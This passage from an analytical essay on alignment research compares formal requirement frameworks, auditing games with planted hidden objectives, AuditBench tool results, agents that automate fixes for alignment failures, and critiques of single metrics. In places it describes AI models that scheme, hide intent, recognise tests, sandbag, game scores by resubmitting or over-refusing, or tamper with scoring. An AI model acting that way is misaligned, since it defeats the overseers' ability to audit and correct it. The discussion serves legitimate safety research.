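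Developers of such systems already deal with this by writing many separate requirements, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua make the practice formal. A requirement is a triple (ℓ, D, τ). The loss function ℓ measures how badly the model h does on an example, D is the distribution from which the examples come, and τ is the highest average loss that counts as acceptable. One requirement might limit imitation loss on ordinary roads, and another might limit the probability of a collision, with D consisting mostly of hazards. A further distribution, T, covers all the requirements that matter, including ones nobody used in training. The aim is to find the model that minimises

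P[ the average of ℓ(h, x) over D is greater than τ ], for a requirement (ℓ, D, τ) drawn from T.

This is the probability that the model fails a randomly chosen requirement. Once model A meets the imitation requirement, imitating people more closely doesn't lower this probability, so it can't make up for a failure on hazards.

Researchers would therefore share a family of requirements, without having to find one objective that captures everything. Existing alignment work fits this form fairly well. OpenAI's suite of test scenarios for the Model Spec is already close to a list of such triples, and a reward model could serve as the loss in some of them. The loss can depend on the model as well as the example, so researchers could in principle use interpretability to compute it from the network's activations, though the paper gives no example of this.

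To find out whether success on the training requirements is misleading, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define a misalignment gap. For each requirement, take the amount by which the model's average loss exceeds the threshold, count it as zero if the model passes, and square it. The gap is

G(h) = (the average of this over T) − (the average of this over the training requirements).

A large gap means the training requirements made the model look better than it is. A small gap is reassuring only if the model also did well in training, since a model that does equally badly at everything has no gap.

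Their Theorem 1 gives the amount of evaluation that is enough to measure the gap. The evaluators first fix the model. They draw N fresh requirements from T and test the model on k new examples of each, then do the same with N draws from the training requirements, and subtract the second average from the first. If all losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1, and

N = 8 ln(4/δ) / ε² and k = 1/ε, both rounded up,

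then the estimate is within ε of the true gap with probability at least 1 − δ.

If ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm of 80 is about 4.382, so N is 3,506 and k is 10. Each of the two averages uses 35,060 examples, for a total of 70,120. These figures don't depend on the model's size or on how its developers trained it, so the theorem covers neural networks of any size.

But an error of 0.1 is large. A model that meets every training requirement but fails one new requirement in ten as badly as possible has a gap of 0.1, and this test might not distinguish it from a perfect model. Reducing ε to 0.01 requires 350,563 fresh requirements and about 70 million examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give an estimator that needs far fewer examples when ε is small, but they prove that the number of fresh requirements must still grow as 1/ε² in the worst case.

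A pass-or-fail test takes less work. Using the paper's formulas, evaluators can draw 600 requirements, test 35 examples of each, and accept the model only if it meets the threshold on every requirement. A model that misses more than 1% of requirements by more than 0.1 will pass at most 5% of the time.

All this concerns checking a finished model. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also have a training method that repeatedly shifts weight towards the requirements a model fails and combines the resulting models. Under strong assumptions, the combined model satisfies every training requirement. They leave open how many training requirements a model needs before it does well on unseen ones, so at present the theory provides a way to detect misalignment, relative to T, but doesn't guarantee that training will avoid it.

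Vanessa Kosoy's programme is more ambitious, since it aims to cover agents that learn and plan in the world at large. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy (2023) seeks theorems that include regret bounds. An agent's regret is the reward it loses by not knowing from the start what kind of world it is in, and a bound would guarantee that this loss stays small in every world of a stated class. If the reward was what the user wanted, an agent that seized its own off switch would score badly, so a bound would rule that out indirectly. Byrnes, in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, describes this argument and doubts it. Kosoy lists several obstacles. One is that some actions are irreversible, and no agent can learn by trial and error which of two doors leads off a cliff. Another is that the real world is more complicated than any hypothesis an agent can compute with. *Regret Bounds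 for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) addresses this second obstacle by letting a hypothesis leave part of the world's behaviour unspecified. Kosoy thinks the agenda contains many problems that people could work on in parallel, which would help a field that struggles to absorb newcomers.

### Whether the description fits the world

The proofs in all three proposals are about a mathematical description, and somebody has to make sure the description is accurate. Kosoy compares this to computer security, where a provably secure protocol does not help a person whose password is their birthday.

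Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, thinks this problem rules out the larger hopes for guaranteed safe AI. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that internal bugs would not make the landing software fail. The guarantee did not cover a short circuit or the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so perfect software would still leave the other 80%. He adds that bridge engineers get estimates from their models rather than guarantees.

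Biology is even harder. Dickson argues that to predict exactly whether a new virus would harm people, a verifier would need to simulate a human body of some 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, a leading research team simulated a single very simple cell for 20 minutes.

One reader replied that Dickson was attacking a claim that Dalrymple and colleagues hadn't made. Their paper proposes DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. To check this, a verifier needs a description of the machine and a list of pathogens, not a simulated body. The reply seems right, and it shows what a realistic guarantee looks like. But the machine would still make a dangerous sequence missing from the list, so public safety would depend on the people who maintain the list.

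Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the worry that the world is too complex to model by arguing that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. This is a good reply to anyone who prefers testing. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then accurate models of the world must be possible. This is less convincing, because the AI's model might be one that no person can inspect. They concede that accuracy and interpretability may conflict when modelling human behaviour.

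They also recommend including the model's own uncertainty in the guarantee. Suppose a world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. A proof that covers n steps then holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in 10,000, this lower bound is about 90% for 1,000 steps and 37% for 10,000. A system that runs for months takes many more steps, so its guarantee needs either an extremely good model or monitors that detect when the model no longer fits and switch to a simpler backup. The paper proposes the second approach for cars.

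### Whether the requirements stay right

Aligned-PAC doesn't need a world model, because evaluators draw examples from D and observe what happens. But it has a similar weakness in T, the distribution over requirements. The theorems hold for whatever T the developers choose, so an excellent certificate will mean very little if T consists of thousands of near-copies of one requirement.

The weights in T matter too. Suppose a requirement not to help with biological weapons makes up one part in 1,000 of T. A sample of 600 requirements misses it 55% of the time, and the certificate allows failures on up to 1% of T in any case. The developers can give the requirement more weight, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give hazards more weight than they have on the road. But then someone has to decide how much it counts relative to all the others, which is the trade-off between values that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues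 said no single number could settle.

Another problem is obtaining 3,506 fresh requirements. They have to be independent draws from T, and a team that writes both the training and test sets will probably forget the same things in both. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could generate requirements from a description of the intended behaviour, but they recognise that the agent and the model under test might have the same blind spots.

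Even a well-chosen set may not last. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that any fixed statement of values fails for a combination of reasons: facts about what people choose don't settle what they ought to choose, values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, and a capable AI changes the world for which its developers wrote the specification. The paper's best example is consent. Developers might require an assistant to get a user's approval before any important step, and when they write the rule, approval is a good sign of consent. Later the assistant becomes part of the user's life and builds so much trust that the user approves almost anything. The system still meets the requirement, but approval is no longer a good sign of consent.

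Researchers have partial remedies for each problem, but Spizzirri claims that the remedies undermine one another. For example, developers can handle conflicting values by keeping several objectives instead of one, but that doesn't help if the meaning of those objectives changes. He admits that this doesn't rule out a fixed specification that works.

Spizzirri objects only to closed specifications, which no longer respond to what happens when people use the system. He accepts that a closed specification is often adequate for a bounded tool that people monitor from outside. This fits the rest of the evidence. "This assistant does no harm" will probably change in meaning over time, which is unlikely for "this program never reads memory it doesn't own". His objection applies to prose as well as mathematics, because he counts written constitutions among the specifications that go out of date.

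Supporters of guarantees can answer that they would revise their specifications. But revision takes work in both frameworks. A proof about the old specification doesn't automatically carry over to the new one. In Aligned-PAC, if developers change the model in response to a test, the evaluators need fresh requirements for the next test or a more elaborate analysis. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that a generator which adapts to the model's behaviour falls outside the assumptions of their present theorems. A guarantee therefore has to be easy to produce again if it is to stay current as the world changes.

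### What cheap proofs change

For most of the history of formal verification, proofs took so much labor that this alone was enough to deter most people. Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, gives the example of seL4, the verified core of an operating system. Verifying its 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, or roughly 340 lines per person per year.

AI has changed this quickly. In 2024 a Google DeepMind system reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. On a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 software specifications, general-purpose models produced verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language but only 27% in another. In 2026 a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer, in Lean, and proved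 that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data.

AI has done so well at mathematics partly because mathematics is a rare case where the training signal can match the goal. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua explain that when the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem, a proof that passes a sound checker is exactly what people wanted. Dalrymple argues in the ARIA interview that an AI has much less room to cheat on a proof than on a set of tests, because a program can pass tests by being right only on the cases tested, while a proof has to cover all cases.

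This removes a standard objection to formal work in alignment, that it would take too long. It also makes definitions easier to try out. A researcher who proposes a definition of harm could ask an AI to derive its consequences, and drop the definition if any are absurd. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to find cases where two candidate specifications disagree, so that people can look at those cases and choose.

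People still have to choose what to prove. Ammann writes in the programme thesis that as AI takes over the search for proofs, what people have to trust narrows to the specifications and the assumptions around them. For example, the zlib theorem states that decompression returns the original data, which is also true of a program that leaves every file unchanged. Anyone relying on that theorem alone would have to notice, without help from the proof checker, that it doesn't require any compression.

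Choosing a definition is much harder for words like "safe". Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that a system cannot be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once. They define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, trust as the assumption that the system is safe, and general intelligence as always matching or exceeding human capability. Someone who would call a system safe even if it occasionally gets a fact wrong can accept the proof without changing their plans. As proofs become easier to produce, alignment researchers will have many more theorems of this kind, both encouraging and discouraging. Data privacy researchers settled on a definition, differential privacy, that many of them were willing to build on. Alignment researchers have not yet agreed on a definition of "safe", and ARIA is funding work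 on how the people affected by a system could help decide which risks are acceptable.

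## The case for a shared score

Researchers who can't agree on a definition of "safe" may still agree that one method catches more bad behaviour than another. A shared score is appealing because it requires only a test whose results most of the field accepts, not a theory of human values or a model of the world.

Marks contrasts alignment with other parts of machine learning. Developers of reinforcement learning algorithms try to raise the average reward in standard environments, and efficiency researchers try to raise throughput, but alignment researchers have no such number. Suppose a method fixes reward hacking but does nothing for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The researcher in Marks's imagined dialogue can't say whether that is real progress on alignment without knowing how the method works.

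He thinks the lack of a shared score causes four problems. The field is hard to grow, because newcomers don't know what to work on. Nobody can measure which lines of research deserve more investment, so people argue about whether interpretability, for example, is promising. A few prominent researchers steer everyone else, and since they disagree with one another, some of them must be wrong. And researchers have little idea whether a project is going well until the paper is out and other people react to it.

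### A test with a known answer

Marks's proposal depends on auditing games, in which one group of researchers gives a model a hidden flaw and another group looks for it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), four teams investigated a model that had learned to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly. A game like this has a known answer, but people can't replay it once they have heard the answer, and expert auditors are scarce.

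An AI agent can start afresh as often as an experiment requires. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Marks, trentbrick and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that chats with the model, searches its training data and uses interpretability tools. It won the same game 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its early ideas, and when the team ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. The team could also compare win rates with different tools, and found that interpretability tools and the training data search were key to winning.

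Marks considers comparing tools more important than the agent itself. He proposes that auditing researchers aim to build tools that raise an agent's success rate on a standard set of games. Someone who works on model diffing would measure whether their technique helps an agent discover, say, that a model trained on insecure code has become broadly misaligned, rather than ask whether the differences it reports look plausible. This gives interpretability researchers a way to measure their tools that they don't get from assistance games, which ignore the inside of the network, or from guaranteed safe AI, which can work without interpretability.

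Sheshadri and colleagues have since carried out much of this plan with AuditBench. Their agent could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it also had one other tool. The agent ended each investigation by listing ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Extra tool | Runs in which the agent found the planted behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Model continues raw text, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
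| Model writes the user's next message, with the same kind of helper | 53.2% |
| Agent's side writes the start of the model's answer, with the same kind of helper | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| "Honesty steering", which shifts the activations towards honest answers | 22.3% |

The first three tools gave no advantage without the helper model. Honesty steering cut the success rate by more than a third, though it sounds as if it should make an audit easier. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced accurate clues when tested alone but still didn't help the agent. The agent might use the tool too little, lose the clue among noise, or fail to turn it into a hypothesis. Researchers could have debated these tools for a long time without learning this.

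### Whether a number can guide discovery

In the discussion under Marks's post, Ngo objected to more than the quality of this particular number. He argued that great science replaces the concepts in which a field states its problems, so the old and new ideas can't be compared on one scale. Predicting which puzzles in biology Darwin's theory would solve, for example, was about as hard as coming up with the theory. Ngo also thinks alignment is a serious problem partly because machine learning came to focus on improving scores and never tried to explain in depth how its systems think. If alignment researchers imitate it, they will steer away from the explanations they should be contributing.

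Ngo regards Marks's four costs as signs of health. He argues that the subject is confusing, so junior researchers ought to be unsure what to work on. They should try to understand misalignment better than anyone else, rather than optimise a proxy someone else designed. In his view, good researchers can judge their own projects, and they get feedback from whether their theories predict what happens, regardless of how their peers receive the paper. He imagines someone telling Einstein that his thought experiments about riding light beams make the field hard to grow, and that he should pick a metric instead.

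Marks replied that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real. Physicists did this in 1945, when they produced a bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible. He accepted that young fields tend to be confused in the four ways he listed, but that doesn't mean they should turn down an advance that makes good research easier to recognise. He was proposing one specific metric, after a good deal of technical work, rather than inviting everyone to invent metrics, and he wanted to hear what was wrong with it.

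Marks seems right that measurement and understanding can go together, but his example of nuclear fission doesn't fully support his case. Nobody would have discovered fission by trying to get more energy out of a gram of TNT, and the size of the nuclear explosion confirmed a theory that physicists already had. Marks concedes that people may not know which problem an insight will solve until they have the insight. A score is therefore more useful for checking methods than for choosing directions. This limit matters more if alignment still needs many new concepts. One participant in the discussion thought it needed only a modest number, because the aim is to build machines with certain properties and engineering can advance well ahead of science.

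### Planted flaws and natural ones

Marks himself raises the more practical worry that if all the evidence comes from models with planted flaws, researchers may develop tools that work only on such models. Planting flaws does let an experimenter count the ones the auditor missed. For natural flaws, Marks suggests auditing models already in public use and checking the results against problems that users found later, such as the reward hacking of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the sycophancy of a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew. That would be more realistic, but the list of known problems would still leave out anything nobody has noticed.

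AuditBench gives some idea of how much the method of planting a behaviour matters. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the same behaviours in two ways, training some models on fictional documents that described the behaviour and others on conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained all the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. The best tool found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on the document-trained models with the weaker training against confession. On the conversation-trained models it gave only a modest gain over plain chat, and most of that gain disappeared with the stronger training. If the way a flaw enters a model can change the results this much, a ranking of tools on planted flaws may not hold for flaws that arise by accident.

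Others discussing Marks's post pointed out that today's models are bad at keeping secrets, so talking to them works better than it would on a system worth worrying about. One said that even an auditor with a perfect record of finding planted flaws wouldn't persuade them that a new model was aligned, because a capable system might exploit whatever auditors can't see. This is a strong objection to using the score to certify that a model is aligned, but a weaker one to using it to compare tools, which is what Marks wants it for.

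Developers already use a related number on models without planted flaws. An auditing agent puts the model in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it could prevent by harming people, and a second model grades what it does. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, calls this score very imperfect but the best alignment metric so far, and credits it with guiding the company's fixes during 2025. A model could score well because it recognises a test. Anthropic found a dataset that was making Claude Opus 4.5 better at recognising tests and removed it. The final model recognised them less often and behaved better, so Leike thinks test recognition explains only a minor part of the improvement.

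### Agents that climb the score

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested what a score makes possible when AI agents do the research. They chose ten alignment failures that already had public benchmarks. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small open model and shared the results on a leaderboard. Each method had about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a run lasted up to 48 hours. The agents knew which benchmarks counted but never saw the test questions, and they couldn't copy answers from a stronger model.

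Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the study calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed:

closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

A model that goes from 0.5 to 0.8 has closed 0.6 of its gap to 1. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 0.6, 0.6 and 0 has an ordinary average of 0.4 but a geometric mean of 0, while a method that closes 0.4 on all three scores 0.4 on both measures. Even if the first method closed 0.01 on the third benchmark instead of 0, its geometric mean would be only about 0.15. An agent can't make up for neglecting one benchmark by doing very well on the others.

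The best methods closed the following shares, according to Chen and colleagues.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | Under pressure, asserts what it otherwise treats as false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
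| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives way to a user's stated belief | 26% |

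These figures don't show which failure is easiest to fix, since the benchmarks and models differ from row to row. The geometric mean also lowers some of them. In a side experiment on sycophancy, the agents could use only supervised fine-tuning (training a model to imitate example answers) on public data. Their best method closed 41% of the gap on one benchmark and 1.5% on another, and its overall score was 6%.

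Chen and colleagues then checked whether the gains held outside the benchmarks that the agents had optimised. For each failure, they used one further benchmark that the agents had not been told about, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten. Some of these tests were more demanding than others, because the one for power seeking used new games from a benchmark the agents had already worked on, while the one for prompt injection used a different kind of task. The gains also carried over when the researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In Petri audits, where one model invents scenarios and a judge grades the worst behaviour in the conversation, the new methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure.

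### The comparison with human researchers

The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had published on at least one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours per idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour to run.

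Chen and colleagues rightly decline to treat the comparison between researchers and agents as a direct contest. Each researcher submitted a written plan and never saw a result, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure. The study reports the agents' best result, which is bound to be partly luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both kept the model's general abilities intact and scored above zero. This may understate the researchers' ability, because under a geometric mean a plan gets zero if it misses on a single benchmark, and its author had no chance to fix it. The participants may also not represent the strongest researchers in the field.

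A fairer comparison is between 30 runs in which agents started from a human idea and 30 in which they chose their own direction. The human ideas made no difference to the final score, so on these problems the benchmarks contributed more than the ideas did. This supports Marks's claim that the bottleneck is knowing what counts as progress, at least where someone has already built the measure.

In the last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the safety gap using about 2,400 training examples. The released version, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. Petri was both the target and the measure in this experiment, so the result was not checked independently, as the results for the smaller models were. None of the experiments tested whether the gains survive heavy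 reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### What a narrower score would have rewarded

Some of the study's most useful evidence comes from runs in which Chen and colleagues deliberately weakened the score. They gave one team a single benchmark for prompt injection. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap there, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two other prompt injection benchmarks, so the model got worse on one of them. An outsider who saw only the 70.9% would have concluded that the problem was mostly solved. They repeated the test on jailbreaks with three teams, each with its own benchmark. All three teams made progress on their own benchmark, but the average change on the others was close to zero.

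Combining benchmarks doesn't remove every easy way to gain points. In two longer runs, agents worked on ten failures at once in larger models. The plain geometric mean was too harsh, because the models were already close to safe on most of the ten and a single failure that didn't improve would have reduced the score to zero. Chen and colleagues therefore multiplied the share of failures that improved by the geometric mean over those failures. Under this formula, a method that closes 0.2 of the gap on all ten scores 0.2, and so does a method that closes 0.4 on five and leaves the other five unchanged. Whether the two resulting models are equally safe is a judgement about which failures matter, but the formula gives them the same score without anyone having to justify that judgement.

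The agents also found that a model looks safer if it refuses more. In the run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring method reached 48.0 out of 100, but it made the model refuse harmless requests. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly increased such refusals, and the best method that passed reached 21.6. Of the 73 methods they rejected in that run, 69 failed on refusals. The rule worked because they had foreseen this side effect, and there would be no rule against one that nobody foresaw.

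Even the checks planned in advance were loose. In the main study, a method could lower the model's score on an instruction-following test by up to about 11 points and still pass, because the test was too small to detect a smaller drop reliably. The score fell for all ten winning methods, and for five of them the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points.

It is also unclear how much gains near the top of the leaderboard matter. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different places on the leaderboard, using Petri's 10-point scale, on which lower is safer. On prompt injection, the untrained model got 8.7, a mid-ranked method 2.5 and the top-ranked method 2.1. On deception, the mid-ranked method got 5.4 and the top-ranked method 5.7, a difference within the noise. They tested only four methods per failure and leave the question open. The results so far suggest that the score is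 good at separating poor methods from decent ones, but that rankings near the top are less trustworthy.

Chen and colleagues confirmed outright cheating by the agents in only 39 of 1,601 cases. Most of these agents resubmitted the same model to get a lucky score, and no such attempt became a reported result. The researchers warn that a system that pursued high scores more aggressively could tamper with the scoring itself.

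### Research that no score can grade

All ten failures had benchmarks before the agents began. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) sorts research by how people can evaluate it, which helps show how far this success might extend.

In "number-go-up" work, such as reducing a model's rate of sycophancy, the main question is whether a clear quantitative measure improved. In "normal science", people ask whether an experiment was sound, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts. Much alignment research is normal science, including the finding that models trained on insecure code become misaligned in other ways. A single number doesn't settle these questions, but experiments and mathematics constrain the answers, and Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging such work. "Conceptual" research is whatever people can evaluate only by thinking and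 arguing about it. He includes much of philosophy and futurism and, within alignment, threat models, overall strategies and attempts to formalise ideas such as agency. He thinks people have a much weaker record of judging conceptual research.

Carlsmith classifies research by how people check it, not by how much imagination it takes. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but physicists could test its predictions, so he doesn't count it as conceptual research. This somewhat weakens Ngo's use of Einstein, because a field can evaluate a revolutionary idea without having a metric for it in advance, provided experiments can eventually test it. Some alignment proposals can be tested this way. Assistance games were once purely theoretical, but Laidlaw and colleagues later compared them with other methods in Minecraft. However, a developer may have to decide whether to trust a new model before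 any such test is possible.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine that decision in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research needed to show that the next generation is safe. This research produces an estimate of the probability that the new model isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if every agent is honest, because some of the steps are "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criterion of success and which humans judge in systematically flawed ways.

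One of these steps is to decide how much we can infer about the real danger from a result on a proxy. Nobody can safely put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm to see what it does, so every score comes from some substitute situation. Another step is to combine the evidence. If someone begins with even odds on whether a model is scheming, and ten independent studies each make it three times likelier that it isn't, the odds that it isn't rise to about 59,000 to 1. But if all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, they may be worth no more than one study, which would make the odds 3 to 1. Each study could be correct within its stated uncertainty, and the error of multiplying their results as if they were independent wouldn't show up on a leaderboard. Engineers can combine proofs about separate sensors because they can establish that the sensors fail independently,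 which is much harder to establish about studies by copies of the same AI model.

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make this worse in some ways. Training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice. Agents will also start to design their own metrics, and any hidden flaw in a metric will carry over into all the later research that optimises it. In most sciences, later results would eventually expose the problem, but in alignment the first sign might be the release of a misaligned model.

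Chen and colleagues accept this argument but say it doesn't apply to their own experiments, since a benchmark rather than a fallible person decided whether each fix worked. That is true of the search for fixes, but people did the fuzzy parts of the job, which were choosing the ten failures, picking the benchmarks, setting the limits on refusals and judging what the results mean for a deployed model. Chen and colleagues propose that people keep choosing the benchmarks. They also acknowledge that their agents can't work on a failure that is too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

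Leike is more hopeful that the measurable area can grow. In *Alignment is not solved* he suggests writing a rubric for a kind of research, letting an agent optimise it, and repairing the rubric until it is hard to game, though he also reports that his team spent much of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. Bowkis and colleagues would begin with research problems that people have solved since an agent's training data ended. The agent can't have seen the solutions, so its judgements could be scored against them. Carlsmith similarly suggests having physicists from other specialities try to reach recent results in string theory with an AI's help. A good score would show that the method works on questions people have managed to answer, but someone would still have to judge whether it carries over to a model more capable than people are.

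## The case for keeping several approaches or waiting

Some researchers don't want the field to adopt any of these objects as its single framework, because they think alignment is several problems that no one object could cover. Others want to wait. They think one object may eventually be enough, but that researchers don't yet understand concepts such as agency or deception well enough to choose it. Better theory could change the minds of the second group, but not the first.

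### Three ideals that compete

Jha and colleagues make the most direct case that alignment has no single subject. They point out that "aligned" describes a relation, so anyone who uses the word has to say what should be aligned with what. Their three ideals differ on both points.

| Ideal | What should be aligned | With what |
|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour that developers can measure locally | The developer's intentions |
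| Social judiciousness | AI systems in the settings where people use them | Some outside standard of what is good for society |
| Takeover avoidance | What a very capable future system tries to bring about | Aims that do not involve taking over |

A model that hallucinates less is more reliable at its tasks and spreads less misinformation. Someone worried about a takeover may still object, because reducing hallucinations also makes the model more competent. If the model had hidden aims, it would then be better at scheming against its overseers or deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities. From this point of view, reducing hallucinations may be undesirable without specific countermeasures.

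This example is only a possibility, and Jha and colleagues leave it to future experiments to determine how often work against hallucination increases the abilities a scheming model would need. Some of their other examples are firmer. A recommender system that maximises clicks does what its developer asked, but may also make its users addicted or polarised. A language model trained not to write down objectionable reasoning can learn to hide its intent, so that it looks better but is harder to oversee.

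Jha and colleagues conclude from such conflicts that no single ideal can unify the others. They may be right about ideals, but the conflicts don't rule out a common formal object. Speed and fuel economy conflict in a car, and engineers describe both with the same physics. A more serious obstacle is that the ideals apply to different things. Speed and fuel economy are properties of one car, whereas the three ideals concern a model's measurable outputs, a whole social setting, and the aims of a system that nobody has yet built. Anyone proposing a common object would have to say which of these it describes.

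Jha and colleagues see a practical risk in using the word "alignment" for all the ideals, even if, as a milder objection holds, the ideals rarely conflict in practice. They accept that some projects serve more than one ideal with little harm to the rest. Filtering harmful material out of training data, for example, may help with both takeover avoidance and social judiciousness, and barely affects how well a model does its tasks. But the European Union's AI Act refers to alignment with human intent and calls for evaluations of models without distinguishing the ideals, so a regulator worried about demographic bias could end up with an audit of whether a model can copy itself to other computers.

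They also say that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who give the risk low priority must mostly find it implausible. This weakens the case for permanent division, because the disagreement is about facts and evidence could narrow it.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, also treats alignment as a class of problems. The framework comes from economics, where a "principal", such as a company's owner, delegates a task to an "agent", such as a manager. When the agent is an AI system, it can fail because its objective differs from what people want, because nobody can see or check what it is doing, or because the people it affects want different things. Fixing one of these problems doesn't fix the others, so a system with a perfect objective can still fail people who can't check its outputs. LaCroix would therefore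 have institutions decide whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what sacrifices. However, LaCroix describes all three failures within one framework, which economists have developed mathematically and which also underlies assistance games. The argument therefore counts more against a single solution to alignment than against a single language for describing it.

### Definitions of fairness that provably conflict

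Jha and colleagues argue from examples, but researchers who study the fairness of algorithms have proved that reasonable ideals can conflict. The best-known dispute concerned COMPAS, Northpointe's tool for estimating how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high-risk. Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating meant the same for both groups, because the same share of each group's high-risk defendants went on to reoffend.

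Both findings were correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that a tool that is fair in Northpointe's sense can't have equal error rates when the groups reoffend at different rates. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends (the base rate). Precision is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and the true positive rate is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags. The false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags, is then

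p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × true positive rate.

Suppose precision is 0.8 and the true positive rate is 0.6 in both groups, but half of group A reoffends and only a fifth of group B does.

| Per 1,000 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Rightly flagged (60% of these) | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged in total (80% of them rightly) | 375 | 150 |
| Wrongly flagged | 75 | 30 |
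| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 15% | 3.75% |

People in group A who will not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged as people in group B who will not reoffend. To lower group A's false positive rate to 3.75% at the same precision, the tool would have to flag 15% of group A's reoffenders instead of 60%. The conflict disappears if the two groups have equal base rates or if the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

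In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Even if precision and true positive rates had been equal across the two groups, the false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the black defendants who reoffended.

This is good evidence for keeping several measures. Reducing "fairness" to one number would have meant choosing between ProPublica's concern and Northpointe's, and people who saw only the number wouldn't have known about the choice. In *Embracing Contradiction*, Dai and Xiao (2025) argue for keeping all the metrics, even when no system can satisfy them all, because each one records what some group of people means by fairness, and dropping it removes that group's view from the assessment. They also expect a model trained on several conflicting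 measures to have less room to exploit the quirks of any one of them. That fits Chen and colleagues' finding that agents given a single benchmark showed little or no improvement on the others.

But people found the conflict only by writing the definitions down. Until then, each side could say that the other had misunderstood the word "fair". Each definition is a condition on the same table of right and wrong predictions for people who did and didn't reoffend, which is why Chouldechova could derive the conflict in one line of algebra. The table is a shared formal object, and researchers can use it without agreeing on which definition of fairness is best.

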